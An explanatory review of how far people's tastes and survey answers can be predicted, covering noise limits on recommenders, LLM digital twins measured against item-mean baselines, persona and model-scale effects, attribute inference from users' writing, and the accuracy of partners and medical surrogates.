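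For everyday photographs, the split depends on whether the correlations between ratings are squared. Brielmann and Pelli (2019), in *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, squared them and attributed 19% of the variance in beauty ratings to shared taste, 58% to personal taste and 23% to noise, meaning ratings that didn't repeat. In the kind of analysis that Hönekopp and Leder used, the correlation between two people's ratings is already the share of variance they have in common, once differences in their averages are set aside, so squaring it makes shared taste look smaller. Without the squaring, the same correlations would give roughly 40% shared taste, 48% personal taste and 12% noise. This recalculation, which is not in the paper, puts such photographs much closer to faces than to abstract paintings.

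### Noise as a limit on every predictor

If part of every rating is noise, a prediction can miss even when it captures the person's taste exactly. Researchers on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products, call the resulting limit on accuracy the magic barrier. Said, Jain and colleagues (2012), in *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, define it as the lowest error that any recommendation algorithm can expect. Working with a commercial film site, they showed how to estimate it by asking users again for their opinions of films they had already rated.

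*Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017) reports an experiment in which people rated the same film trailers several times. Only 35% always gave the same rating, about 50% gave two different ratings, and 15% gave three or more. A recommender's measured error therefore depends partly on when its users gave their ratings, and a small lead over a rival may disappear when the same users rate again.

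The variance components from Leder and colleagues can be used to calculate the barrier for their paintings and faces. The next table shows the typical error, in points on the seven-point scale, for predictors with progressively more information. Each error is the square root of the remaining variance. This calculation is not in the paper, and it counts the small differences between sessions as noise.

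| What the predictor knows | Error for paintings | Error for faces |
|---|---|---|
| The overall average rating | 1.70 | 1.62 |
| Also the item mean of each picture | 1.56 | 1.21 |
| Also the person's average rating | 1.43 | 1.09 |
| Also the person's private taste | 0.84 | 0.72 |

For paintings, knowing the item means exactly reduces the error by only 0.14 points, while knowing private taste reduces it by a further 0.59. For faces, knowing the item means reduces the error slightly more than knowing private taste does. The last row is the magic barrier. To get an error below the third row's, a model needs to know something about the person besides how high they tend to rate, but it doesn't need their separate rating of every picture.

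A model that predicts people's ratings as well as their own earlier ratings do can still improve, because the earlier ratings contain noise too. The women's two ratings of the paintings correlated at 0.71. A model that captured a woman's stable taste exactly would correlate with either rating at √0.71, or about 0.84.

The barrier also differs between people. Said and Bellogín (2018) distinguish "easy" users, whose ratings are consistent and who have a low barrier, from "difficult" ones. If everyone rates each object only once, difficult users are hard to tell from people with unusual tastes. *The perceptual primacy of feeling* fitted image-recognition models to each person's beauty ratings of photographs. The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.43 on average, but at −0.08 for the least predictable person. That person may have had a taste that the models couldn't represent, or may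 have answered almost at random.

All these estimates assume that people judge afresh each time. If people instead remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent, the estimates will understate noise and overstate stable taste. Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli (2023) measured this effect in *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*. They showed 50 people 75 varied photographs, each with a short name such as Liv or Fred, and asked them to rate each photograph's beauty on a seven-point scale. The participants later rated the photographs again, and also rated them from memory when shown only the names.

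The difference between the first and second ratings had a standard deviation of 0.91 points. For ratings from memory it was 2.23, after a correction for lucky guesses about which name belonged to which photograph. The researchers treated the second rating as a combination of a memory and a fresh impression, each weighted by its reliability, which is one divided by its variance. Subtracting the reliability of memory leaves that of the fresh impression:

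1/σ² = 1/0.91² − 1/2.23², so σ ≈ 1.00.

Memory had therefore hidden a little of the noise. Without memory, the standard deviation would have been about 10% higher. (The paper's abstract gives 10% as the increase in variance, but that increase would have been about 20%.) Memory hides far more noise when people rate very few objects. With a single photograph, correcting for memory raised the standard deviation from 0.24 to 0.52.

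When the photographs differed from one another, their order had no detectable effect on people's ratings. When they were 75 shots of one model in one outfit, ratings drifted towards the rating the person had just given, and changing the order raised the standard deviation from 1.13 to 1.20. Someone comparing forty similar grey sofas is probably closer to the second case.

### Other raters and longer intervals

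Pombo and colleagues collected their repeated ratings within a single survey, and they note that the variance may grow with more time between ratings. Even the one-week interval in the studies by Hönekopp and Leder is short compared with how long people keep a sofa. With a retest after a week, any preference that lasts a week counts as private taste, even a brief liking for green walls. Some of these preferences would change over ten years, and the same analysis would then count them as noise.

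Measuring a person's taste repeatedly can also change it. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* describes one line of research in which people who judge the same images repeatedly tend to rate them lower, and another in which people who have merely seen an image before tend to like it more. If a person's second rating differs from the first, the first viewing may therefore have caused the change.

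The raters were also a narrow group. Leder's were all young women, and many of Hönekopp's were students. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, reanalysed ten public datasets with a total of about 20,000 raters. In one of them, 2,501 people had rated the attractiveness of 102 faces. After Higashi removed each person's average and each face's average, 47% of the variance remained. People had rated each face only once, so this figure combines private taste and noise. It is close to the combined 44% for faces in Leder's much smaller sample.

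Higashi also examined whether people agree about which qualities are desirable and differ only in how much each one matters to them, or whether some prefer the opposite of what most people prefer. For faces, differences in emphasis were enough to describe the data. Among the 553 people who rated artworks, the main difference was between liking abstract and liking figurative art, and 28% fell on the opposite side from the population as a whole. They were the tail of a continuous spread. A model that relied on the average would be wrong about which kind of art they preferred.

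A second group, 129 university students in Japan and China, rated 2,345 of the same artworks and differed from one another much less. Higashi compared a model that had learned from 100 of a person's ratings with a model of the population alone, testing both on that person's remaining ratings. Learning how much weight each person gave to different qualities raised the correlation with those ratings by 0.12 in the first group but only 0.03 in the second. Culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale could explain the difference, and two samples aren't enough to tell which. Leder's figure of 46.5% for private taste therefore describes the women and paintings in that study, and it might be very different for another group rating the same paintings.

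The personal profiles that Higashi's model inferred from artwork ratings showed how much someone preferred abstract art, but not their age, sex or self-reported interest in art. Knowing those three facts about someone would probably have been little help in predicting which paintings they liked.

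## Do stronger models and fuller descriptions predict a particular person better?

A persona is a description of a person, given to a model so that it can predict their answers. Age, sex and a stated interest in art make a thin persona, and researchers have tried much fuller ones. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,058 people in the United States, who spent an average of 2.4 hours each on 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic choices. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes towards hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. They put the same questions to "digital twins", each a language model with one participant's survey record in its prompt.

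This collection of studies is known as the Megastudy. Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as one minus the average gap between a twin's answer and its human's, as a fraction of the answer scale. They also calculated, for each outcome, the correlation across people between the twins' answers and the humans'.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
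| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full record raised accuracy by only 0.014 over a prompt with nothing about the person in it, and its lead over the demographic facts could easily be chance. The correlations differ more, but 0.197 is still weak. (With no persona the correlation should be near zero, because nothing in the prompt distinguishes one participant from another. It may be higher because some studies gave different people different versions of a question.)

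### Why the average is hard to beat

A model can score well on this kind of accuracy by knowing what people in general say. In the invented ratings of three living rooms by Ana, Ben and Cleo, the rooms' mean ratings were 5, 4 and 3. A program that predicted those numbers for everybody would miss the first week's ratings by one point on average, which is an accuracy of 83% on a scale from 1 to 7. But it would predict that Ben likes the bare room best, when he likes it least.

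*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared language models with this kind of program on four public datasets. Their program predicts each person's answer with the average of other participants' answers to the same question. Two of the datasets were Twin-2K-500 and the Megastudy. The third, SocSci210, collects 210 social science experiments. Its creators had fine-tuned, or further trained, an open model called Socrates on answers from 170 of them, and Ahn and colleagues tested it on the other 40. The fourth was ANES, a survey about the 2016 American election, for which earlier researchers had released GPT-3's predictions.

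| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | Model's score on deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | GPT-4.1 | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.3% |
| ANES | GPT-3 | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | Socrates | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.8% |

The item mean predicted better than the models every time. Its one advantage was that it came from real answers to the same question, which the models didn't have. But it used no information about the person, while the models had a persona.

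The comparison explains why the same digital twins looked good in one paper and poor in the next. Toubia and colleagues reported that the twins were 88% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own earlier answers. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed that test, they got 89% for the model and 93% for the item mean. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) similarly noticed in *Synthetic Personalities* that a model with no persona gets many answers right because many questions have one especially common answer. Ahn and colleagues also reviewed 52 empirical papers that favoured using models in place of human respondents. Only six compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and none of those six also tested the item mean.

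The last column of the table removes the item means. For each pair of a person and a question, Ahn and colleagues subtract the human item mean from the person's answer, which leaves a deviation d, and from the model's prediction, which leaves d̂. The score is the squared correlation between the two over all pairs:

R² = Corr(d, d̂)².

It is the share of the variance in people's deviations that a straight-line rule could predict from the model's deviations. Predicting the item mean for everyone earns no credit, because it leaves no deviations to correlate. The score is generous in that a model can earn full credit with deviations that are far too small, as long as they are in proportion to people's. Misjudging the item means lowers a model's score, but this made little difference. When Ahn and colleagues measured GPT-4.1's deviations from its own averages instead, its score in the Megastudy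 rose only from 4.4% to 5.7%.

These scores are small, but they do reflect the individual. Ahn and colleagues reassigned each Megastudy participant's predictions to someone else in the same study 10,000 times, and the score never exceeded 0.036%. The higher score for ANES comes mostly from two of its four questions. GPT-3 scored 21% on ideology and 19% on party identification, but 0.05% on patriotism.

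### How much there was to predict

These low scores wouldn't show a weakness in the models if people's deviations were mostly noise. Twin-2K-500 can be used to check this, because its participants answered some questions again, typically about four weeks later. For the 49 questions that Ahn and colleagues analysed, 61.2% of the variance in deviations recurred on the retest and the rest was noise. The same calculation, which is in neither paper, gives 71% for paintings and 64% for faces in the ratings that Leder and colleagues collected. The survey answers were therefore only slightly noisier than ratings of pictures.

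No predictor could be expected to score above 61.2% on these questions. The model scored 5.28%, about 9% of what was attainable, and most of what it missed was stable.

Only 6.4 of the 61.2 points came from people's general tendencies to give higher or lower answers than others. The other 54.8 were specific to the question, like Ben's liking for the cluttered room. The model used hundreds of answers to other questions and recovered about a third of the general tendencies but only a tenth of the question-specific part. Participants' own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the question-specific part. On the score for deviations, an earlier answer would reach about 37%, seven times the model's score. The 37% is the square of the retest correlation, 0.612, and is not in the paper.

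The model did much better on policy questions than on others. On ten questions about which policies the participants supported, 55.7% of the variance in deviations was stable and question-specific, and the model recovered 13.4 percentage points of it. On 29 other questions, 49.7% was stable and question-specific, and the model recovered 0.4 points. The personas included each participant's political party and ideology, which are directly relevant to policy views but to little else.

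### What fuller personas add

In the Megastudy, Ahn and colleagues held the model fixed and varied only the persona. With random sampling turned off, GPT-4.1 scored 0.10% with an empty persona, 2.19% with demographics, 2.50% with a summary of the person's psychological profile and 4.44% with the full record. Fuller descriptions helped, but 14 demographic facts alone achieved about half the full record's score. Participants answered each question only once, so the predictable share of the variance isn't known exactly. If it was 61.2%, as in Twin-2K-500, the full record still left more than 90% of that share unpredicted.

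Other tests of individual prediction mostly found similar results. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, found a median correlation of 0.028 between digital twins and the people they simulated. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as those people. The posts didn't consistently improve the predictions, and longer extracts didn't reliably reduce the error. The models did best on people with middling traits, for whom an average answer is nearly right. However, *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) reports that full personas significantly improved GPT-5-mini's predictions of people's ratings.

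More description can make predictions worse. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) tested personas on marketing tasks in several industries. Personas that gave only an age and a gender averaged 61.8% accuracy, compared with 52.7% for automatically generated customer profiles and 50.7% for profiles defined by experts. The distance between the internal states that different personas produced in one model also fell by nearly 60% as attributes were added. But these personas describe types of customer, and added detail may be wrong for most people of that type. True facts about one person don't have that problem, and they helped a little in the Megastudy.

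The study closest to the living-room case, *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026), is about design. It used 29 preference tests that organisations had run on UXtweak, a research platform where the three researchers also work. In these tests, 2,073 people chose between layouts, illustrations and other designs. GPT-4.1 picked the same overall favourite as the human group in 53% of 78 tasks, and specific personas made almost no difference. The real groups also usually had clearer favourites than the simulated ones. The study compared groups, so it can't show whether the model would have matched one person's choices any better.

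### What stronger models add

Newer models did not clearly improve on GPT-4.1 in the Megastudy. With the full record and default sampling, GPT-5 scored 2.19% on deviations, Gemini 3 Pro 2.81%, GPT-4.1 3.05%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.14% and DeepSeek 3.44%. GPT-4.1's higher score of 4.44% is not comparable with these because it was obtained without default sampling, which adds randomness to the answers. In Twin-2K-500, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 6.21%, the best of the released versions and about one point above GPT-4.1-mini.

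In the design tests, GPT-5.2 matched the human group's favourite in 65% of tasks, 12 percentage points more than GPT-4.1. Kuric and colleagues conclude that the newer model was not significantly better, but with only 78 tasks they could easily have missed a real improvement.

Fine-tuning on human answers made individual predictions worse. Ahn and colleagues compared two fine-tuned models with their untuned versions. Peng and colleagues had trained one, GPT-4.1, to reproduce participants' earlier survey answers, and Toubia and colleagues had trained the other, GPT-4.1-mini, on 500 personas. In the Megastudy, training widened the spread of predictions on a typical question from 63% of the human spread to 93%, so the simulated population looked more varied. But the model got worse at predicting which person held which view, as the question-specific part that it recovered fell from 4.31 points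 to 1.71. In Twin-2K-500, that part fell from 5.67 points to 0.52.

SocSci210 also shows that a model's score on the studies it was trained on can overstate how well it predicts new ones. One version of Socrates scored 7.57% on the studies in its training data but 0.73% on the held-out studies, where an untuned GPT-4o-mini scored 1.77%.

The models in these comparisons differ in training method as well as size. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of scale by using 85 models with the same architecture and training corpus. They ranged from 0.2 to 12 billion parameters, and their training compute varied a hundredfold. The study then tested 35 larger open models, of up to 70 billion parameters, to see how lower loss translates into accuracy.

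One of their three tasks was to predict how groups answer the World Values Survey. They defined each group by country, sex, age, education, class, religiosity and urban or rural residence. They measured error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the group's answers and the model's probabilities. This error fell steadily as computation grew, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale explained 85% of the variation between models. Among the larger models, the lowest average divergence was 0.23 for India and 0.48 for Myanmar. Ziems and colleagues estimate that about 83 times more computation could bring Myanmar's divergence close to zero if the trend continues.

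Stronger models were less consistently better at simulating groups that rarely appear in the training text. Among the 35 larger models, general ability explained 60% of the variation in how well they simulated Canadians, but only 6% for Pakistanis and 8% for people in Myanmar. The correlation between general ability and simulation accuracy was stronger for regions whose main cities appeared more often in a sample of the corpus. Making models better at mathematics and general knowledge therefore doesn't guarantee a better prior for people the corpus says little about.

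Even a perfect model of a group can't identify which members hold which view. Another task tested predictions about individuals, using Americans' Changing Lives, a survey that has followed the same people since 1986. The models had to predict a person's answer in 2019 from earlier rounds, including their past answers to the same question. The loss also fell steadily with computation on this task, but accuracy rose slowly. The best of the larger models, Yi 1.5 34B, reached 65%. Ziems and colleagues estimate that another five points would take more than 1,000 times the computation, and that accuracy would level off at about 77%. Eight years separate the last two rounds, so some of the error must come from changes in people's lives that their earlier answers couldn't reveal.

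The third task was to predict the choices people made in psychology experiments. Models simulated most of these experiments better with scale, but Ziems and colleagues expect no improvement from scale alone in at least a third. These include studies of attitudes to risk, which vary widely between people and even between sessions with the same person. After fine-tuning on the experiments, models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters still didn't improve with size in four of the five weakest cases.

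For many purposes a good simulation of the group is enough, and it is easier to get right. Peng and colleagues estimate that the twins' average answer to a question is about as accurate as the average of ten real people. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) found that uncorrected simulations misjudged population averages by 24% to 86%, depending on the source of the comparison, but that correcting them with 100 human answers could reduce the error to about 5% or less. They caution that this correction doesn't solve the harder problem of predicting one respondent. A furniture company could use such an estimate to choose which sofa to stock, but a designer would learn little from it about a particular client.

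### Is the information absent or unused?

When a model predicts someone's answer to a new question poorly, the persona may contain little relevant information, or it may contain a good deal that the model fails to use. A stronger model could fix only the second problem. Ahn and colleagues say their comparison between policy questions and other questions can't distinguish between the two.

Their most useful evidence on this comes from a ridge regression, which predicts an answer from a weighted sum of the person's earlier answers. Using the same survey records as the language models, it scored 9.00% on deviations in the Megastudy and 15.35% in Twin-2K-500, compared with 4.44% and 5.28% for the language models. The records therefore contained at least two to three times as much predictable variation as the models extracted. There may be more, because the regression misses any pattern that a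 weighted sum can't express.

Unlike the language models, the regression learned its weights for each question from other participants' answers to that question. It might learn, for example, that people who describe themselves as thrifty also tend to reject a particular price. It was never given the target person's own answer, so its only extra information was how answers go together in the population. A language model has to infer such connections from its training text, where many of them may not appear. The comparison thus shows that the models missed information in the records, but not that better reasoning alone would have found it, since they might also have needed the survey data.

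Both methods missed most of the variation. In Twin-2K-500, 61.2 points were stable. The language model predicted about 5 of them and the regression about 10 more, which leaves roughly 46. (This subtraction isn't in the paper, and it assumes the regression found everything the model did.) A better method might recover some of those 46 points from the records. But people's own earlier answers to the same questions predicted far more than either method did, which suggests that much of the variation concerns things the other 500 questions didn't cover.

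*Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026) also provides direct evidence that models don't fully use the information they receive. The study used a model to rewrite the records of 100 people from Twin-2K-500 under three headings: background, ways of making decisions, and values and preferences. By the data processing inequality, rewriting a record can't add information about the person. Yet held-out answers were predicted more accurately from the rewritten records than from the full transcripts, by 1.27 percentage points for GPT-5.4 nano and 1.19 points for GPT-5.4 mini.

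Most of the gain came from questions about prices and from the part of the profile on values and preferences, including what the person had been willing to pay for other products. Letting the rewriting model draw bolder inferences about the person made no detectable difference. The researchers scored accuracy rather than deviations, so some of the improvement could reflect better guesses about shoppers in general. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) likewise argues that more context isn't enough, and proposes choosing which of a person's earlier answers to use for each prediction.

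Di Cursi and colleagues tested even more directly whether models can use the information they are given. They gave the models a person's personality scores and asked them to fill in the questionnaire to match. The prompt contained everything the models needed, but only GPT-4 clearly translated the scores into consistent answers, and it did so best for two of the five traits. These models are old, and stronger ones should be able to correct this particular failure easily.

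Choices between two AI models' answers may depend more on taste than responses to most survey questions do. *The State of HUMAINE*, a report from Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, draws on 50,769 decisive votes by people in Britain and the United States who had talked to two anonymous models and picked the better one. Predictors based on the conversation identified the winner about 66% of the time. They did well when one response was clearly better, so most of the errors came from close calls. Prolific also had a language model read both responses and gave it the rater's own reasoning from past comparisons, but accuracy changed by only about a point. Adding features that a language model proposed after studying people's choices made the predictions slightly worse.

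Demographics explained only about 1% of the variation in how people judged. A rater's history was more useful for predicting whether they would pick a winner or call a tie. It raised the prediction score from 0.56 to between 0.65 and 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A person's tendency to call ties was thus partly predictable, even though their choice in a close call was not.

Prolific hasn't yet asked people to repeat the same comparisons, so it can't tell how much of the remaining 34% is stable preference and how much is noise. It suggests that 66% may be a natural ceiling, because a single factor explains 65% of the variance in people's ratings. That match is weak evidence, since a share of variance and a rate of correct predictions are different quantities.

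When models mispredict close calls, it could be because they fail to use information in the person's record, because the record lacks the information they need, or because of noise. The evidence is better for survey answers. It suggests that models leave some of the record unused, but that the record probably lacks most of the information needed to predict the answers.

More capable models than those tested were available by December 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which Ahn and colleagues used to help edit their paper but did not test as predictors. Their comparisons go up to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Ziems and colleagues stopped at open models of 70 billion parameters without training for reasoning, and Ye and colleagues used two small versions of GPT-5.4. The regression provides a useful benchmark for the newer models. If one scored 15% from the same Twin-2K-500 records,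 without other people's answers, it would have closed the gap that better knowledge of the population is known to close. A score of 40% would mean that the records already contained most of the missing information.

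## How much can be inferred from what a person has already said and done?

People leave many more traces than a survey record contains. They send messages, order furniture, photograph their kitchens and pick one chatbot answer over another. A model with access to these traces might hardly need to ask people anything. This is the strongest argument against the need for elicitation, because the traces already exist and a more capable model can infer more from them.

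In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) give the example of a forum comment about an intersection where the writer always gets stuck "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre. The researchers gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for personal attributes such as age, location and income. Llama-2 7B got 51% of the attributes right, the larger Llama-2 70B 66%, and GPT-4 85.5%.

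This is consistent with the formal limit, since a stronger model can use more of the information in the comments but can't add to it. The objection therefore depends on how much what people have already said and done reveals about their tastes.

Some things a person has said or done express a preference directly, such as ordering a green sofa or complaining about ceiling lights. Others are clues that only correlate with preferences. For example, living in Melbourne is probably a weak clue to someone's taste in sofas.

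### Personal attributes in ordinary writing

GPT-4 correctly guessed the Reddit users' sex 98% of the time, their location 86%, their age 78% and their income 63%. Staab and colleagues checked these guesses against labels they had made by reading the profiles themselves, not against the users' own answers. Eight attributes for each of 520 people made 4,160 possible facts, and the test covered the 1,066 that the researchers felt reasonably certain about. The overall accuracy of 85.5% therefore applies to about a quarter of the possible facts (a calculation not in the paper), the ones a careful reader could work out from the profiles.

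*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) compares a model's guesses about users with the users' own answers. The researchers collected full ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, removed messages in which people stated demographic facts about themselves, and gave the rest to Llama-3.3-70B. The table shows the model's F1 scores, which combine how often its guesses are right with how many of the true cases it finds (1 is perfect). The last two columns are calculated from numbers in the paper.

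| Attribute | Model's F1 | F1 of always guessing the largest group | Users the model got right | Users in the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 | 81% | 43% |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 | 76% | 66% |
| Age bracket (of four) | 0.51 | 0.23 | 52% | 40% |

When the model could identify a person's country or gender, it typically needed only the first 5% of their messages, compared with 70% for age. A subgroup of 212 Indian participants also reported their income and how they had voted. The model's F1 scores were only 0.56 for income and 0.52 for vote.

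The model's errors followed stereotypes. It treated technical topics as a sign of a male writer and correctly identified only half of the women. It misplaced about half of the Pakistani users, often in the United States or Britain, because they wrote fluent English or had technical skills. It didn't correctly identify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that six frontier models also misjudged authors' ages when the writing style didn't fit the stereotype. Older people often write more formally in ordinary text, so the stereotype helps on average but misleads the model about people who don't fit it.

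A model can infer some things about a person even from material that other people produced. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) tested this with the adverts that people in Australia saw online. Gemini identified their age bracket correctly 41% of the time, compared with 21% for always guessing the most common bracket in the census. Personality is harder to infer. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models judged people's personalities from their writing, and those judgements correlated with the writers' own questionnaire scores at about 0.25 to 0.40. Squaring those correlations shows that the judgements explained about 6% to 16% of the variance in the scores.

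### From attributes to tastes

Knowing someone's age, city or job usually says little about their tastes because people within each group differ so much. Suppose that 60% of people under 40 prefer bare rooms to cluttered ones, that 40% of older people do, and that the two groups are the same size. That would be a large generational difference, but a model that knows someone's age can still guess their preference correctly only 60% of the time. Age supplies 0.03 bits of the 1 bit needed. If the model has to infer the age group from the person's writing and is right 80% of the time, its success rate falls to 56% and the information to 0.01 bits. (These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that errors about age are unrelated to taste.)

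*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) measured how much facts about people explain their answers. Across several datasets of subjective judgements about texts, facts about the raters explained 1.4% to 10.6% of the variance. In an American election survey, facts about the respondents explained more than 70%. This is probably because facts such as party membership are close to being political preferences, whereas nothing on a census form is that close to a preference about lamps.

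Facts chosen for the purpose can predict more. *iNews* (2025) studied how strongly news items affected readers emotionally. The news content alone explained 13.1% of the variance in their ratings, and adding a broad set of facts about the readers raised this to 28.6%. A model that treated each reader as a separate individual reached 31.7%. The facts therefore captured much of what distinguished one reader from another in that analysis, but most of the variance remained unexplained, presumably in part because of noise.

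Many weak clues can also add up. If ten facts were each as informative as age in the bare-room example, and were unrelated among people with the same taste, they could together supply up to 0.29 bits. A long history may contain hundreds of clues, so we can't infer from the low figures for demographics how much a model could learn from everything a person has written.

### Learning from past choices

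Past choices between chatbot answers are closer to a record of taste. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, tested how well models could predict a person's next choice from earlier ones. They used data on 854 people from Chatbot Arena and PRISM, two collections in which users compared answers from different models. They deliberately made the task hard by keeping only comparisons on which five AI judges strongly disagreed.

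SynthesizeMe first has a model predict which answer a user preferred and explain why. It discards the explanations that led to wrong predictions and tests the others on further choices by the same user. A model then writes a persona from the surviving explanations, and the method selects the past choices that best help to predict the rest. The next table shows how often Llama-3.3-70B predicted new choices correctly with each kind of information, where chance is 50%.

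| What the model received | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Demographics | not available | 53.9% |
| The persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Selected past choices | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| The persona and selected past choices | 62.0% | 57.0% |

Past choices helped, while demographics and the persona alone did not. The persona was derived from the same choices, so it seems to have lost much of what made them useful. However, personas did help a smaller model on Chatbot Arena. Accuracy on Chatbot Arena was higher for users with more past choices available, by about 0.8 percentage points per choice over a range of 2 to 15 choices.

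A better model of the population helped even more. When Ryan and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B on many users' choices, it reached 71.5% accuracy on Chatbot Arena and 63.5% on PRISM without any information about the individual. Adding SynthesizeMe personas raised these figures to 72.2% and 64.0%, but both gains were within the margin of error. The median Chatbot Arena user had supplied only seven choices, so personas based on a longer record might have helped more.

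Stronger models didn't consistently gain from SynthesizeMe. On Chatbot Arena, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.1% without information about the user and 66.4% with SynthesizeMe. Ryan and colleagues suggest that Google may have trained Gemini on the public Chatbot Arena data. On PRISM, Gemini's score rose from 56.5% to 57.8%, about what the much weaker Llama scored when given the user's past choices.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, they argue that a pretrained model can already produce the behaviours that different users want and only needs to find the one that suits a particular user. Their system summarises a few of a user's interactions as a short list of numbers and uses it to adjust the model. They report strong results from a single interaction, though that interaction still has to come from the user.

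### Real users and simulated ones

Many tests of personalisation use invented users, whose conversations tend to reveal their preferences more clearly than those of real users. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) compared invented users with real ones. It used 550 conversations from 50 real chatbot users and divided personalisation into three steps: extracting facts about the user, choosing which facts matter for a new request, and writing a response that uses them. Human annotators judged the results of each step.

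The share of extracted facts that were problematic was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for synthetic ones. Over half of the problematic cases were overgeneralisations. For example, a model inferred from one translation request that a user was learning French. In other cases, the model treated details of a task as facts about the user, such as recording five years of marketing experience for someone who had asked for a fictional cover letter.

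The models also selected too many facts as relevant. Each annotator thought that about 20% of the facts should affect the response to a given request, while the models selected 40% to 60%. The five models agreed with one another more than the annotators did, so agreement between models was a poor guide to what people wanted.

In the last step, the researchers gave the models only facts that most annotators had considered relevant. Even so, the annotators rated 54.6% of the personalised responses no better than generic ones. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, but their average ratings were only slightly above neutral. Models acting as judges gave the personalised responses higher ratings than people did, and some favoured responses that merely mentioned a fact about the user.

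More capable models should be able to avoid many of these errors. In a small test, having a trained checker send doubtful facts back for revision raised the annotators' acceptance rate from 58% to above 90%. Training a small model on human judgements raised the share of its selected facts that people considered relevant from 27% to 61%. Predicting which personalised response people would prefer was harder, and the trained predictors' scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.3. The annotators were also judging on behalf of strangers, who might have liked some responses that the annotators disliked. Zhang and colleagues agree that the user should ideally be the judge.

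### How well partners, relatives and Facebook Likes do

Spouses and close relatives have far more evidence of a person's preferences than any chatbot does, often from decades of living together. Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd (2010), in *Older but not wiser*, asked 58 couples to predict each other's ratings of dishes, films and kitchen designs on a four-point scale. They chose somewhat uncommon items so that people couldn't simply remember their partner's opinions.

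The partners predicted the exact rating 40.2% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. They thought they had been right 62% of the time. On kitchens, they were right 33.1% of the time. Always guessing "somewhat like it", which made up 31.7% of all ratings, would have done almost as well, though this comparison is not in the paper and kitchen ratings alone may have been distributed differently. Couples who had been together for about 41 years did worse than couples who had been together for two, partly because they more often assumed that their partner shared their taste.

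Partners know something specific about each other's preferences. Pollmann and Scheibehenne (2015), in *An Information Theory Account of Preference Prediction Accuracy*, asked 199 newlywed couples which of 12 restaurant dishes their partner would order. People correctly identified 1.34 times as many liked dishes and 1.87 times as many disliked ones as they would be expected to by guessing at random with the same proportions of yes and no. This comparison doesn't control for the popularity of particular dishes, so some of the advantage may reflect widely shared tastes. *Accuracy of Food Preference Predictions in Couples* (Scheibehenne, Mata and Richter, 2019), which used a survey of 2,854 people in Germany, found that partners predicted stereotypical food preferences better than idiosyncratic ones.

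Doctors rely on relatives' predictions when a patient can't communicate. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who would decide for them. The surrogates correctly predicted what the patient would want in hypothetical emergencies about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had picked were no more accurate than next of kin. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, gives a median agreement of 71%.

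Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a simple rule based on what most Americans say they want. It predicted that patients would accept life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where the two could be compared, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* shows that surrogates can score highly without personal knowledge of the patient. They were right 96% of the time about whether a patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, but 97.5% of the patients wanted it, so answering yes for everyone would have been slightly more accurate.

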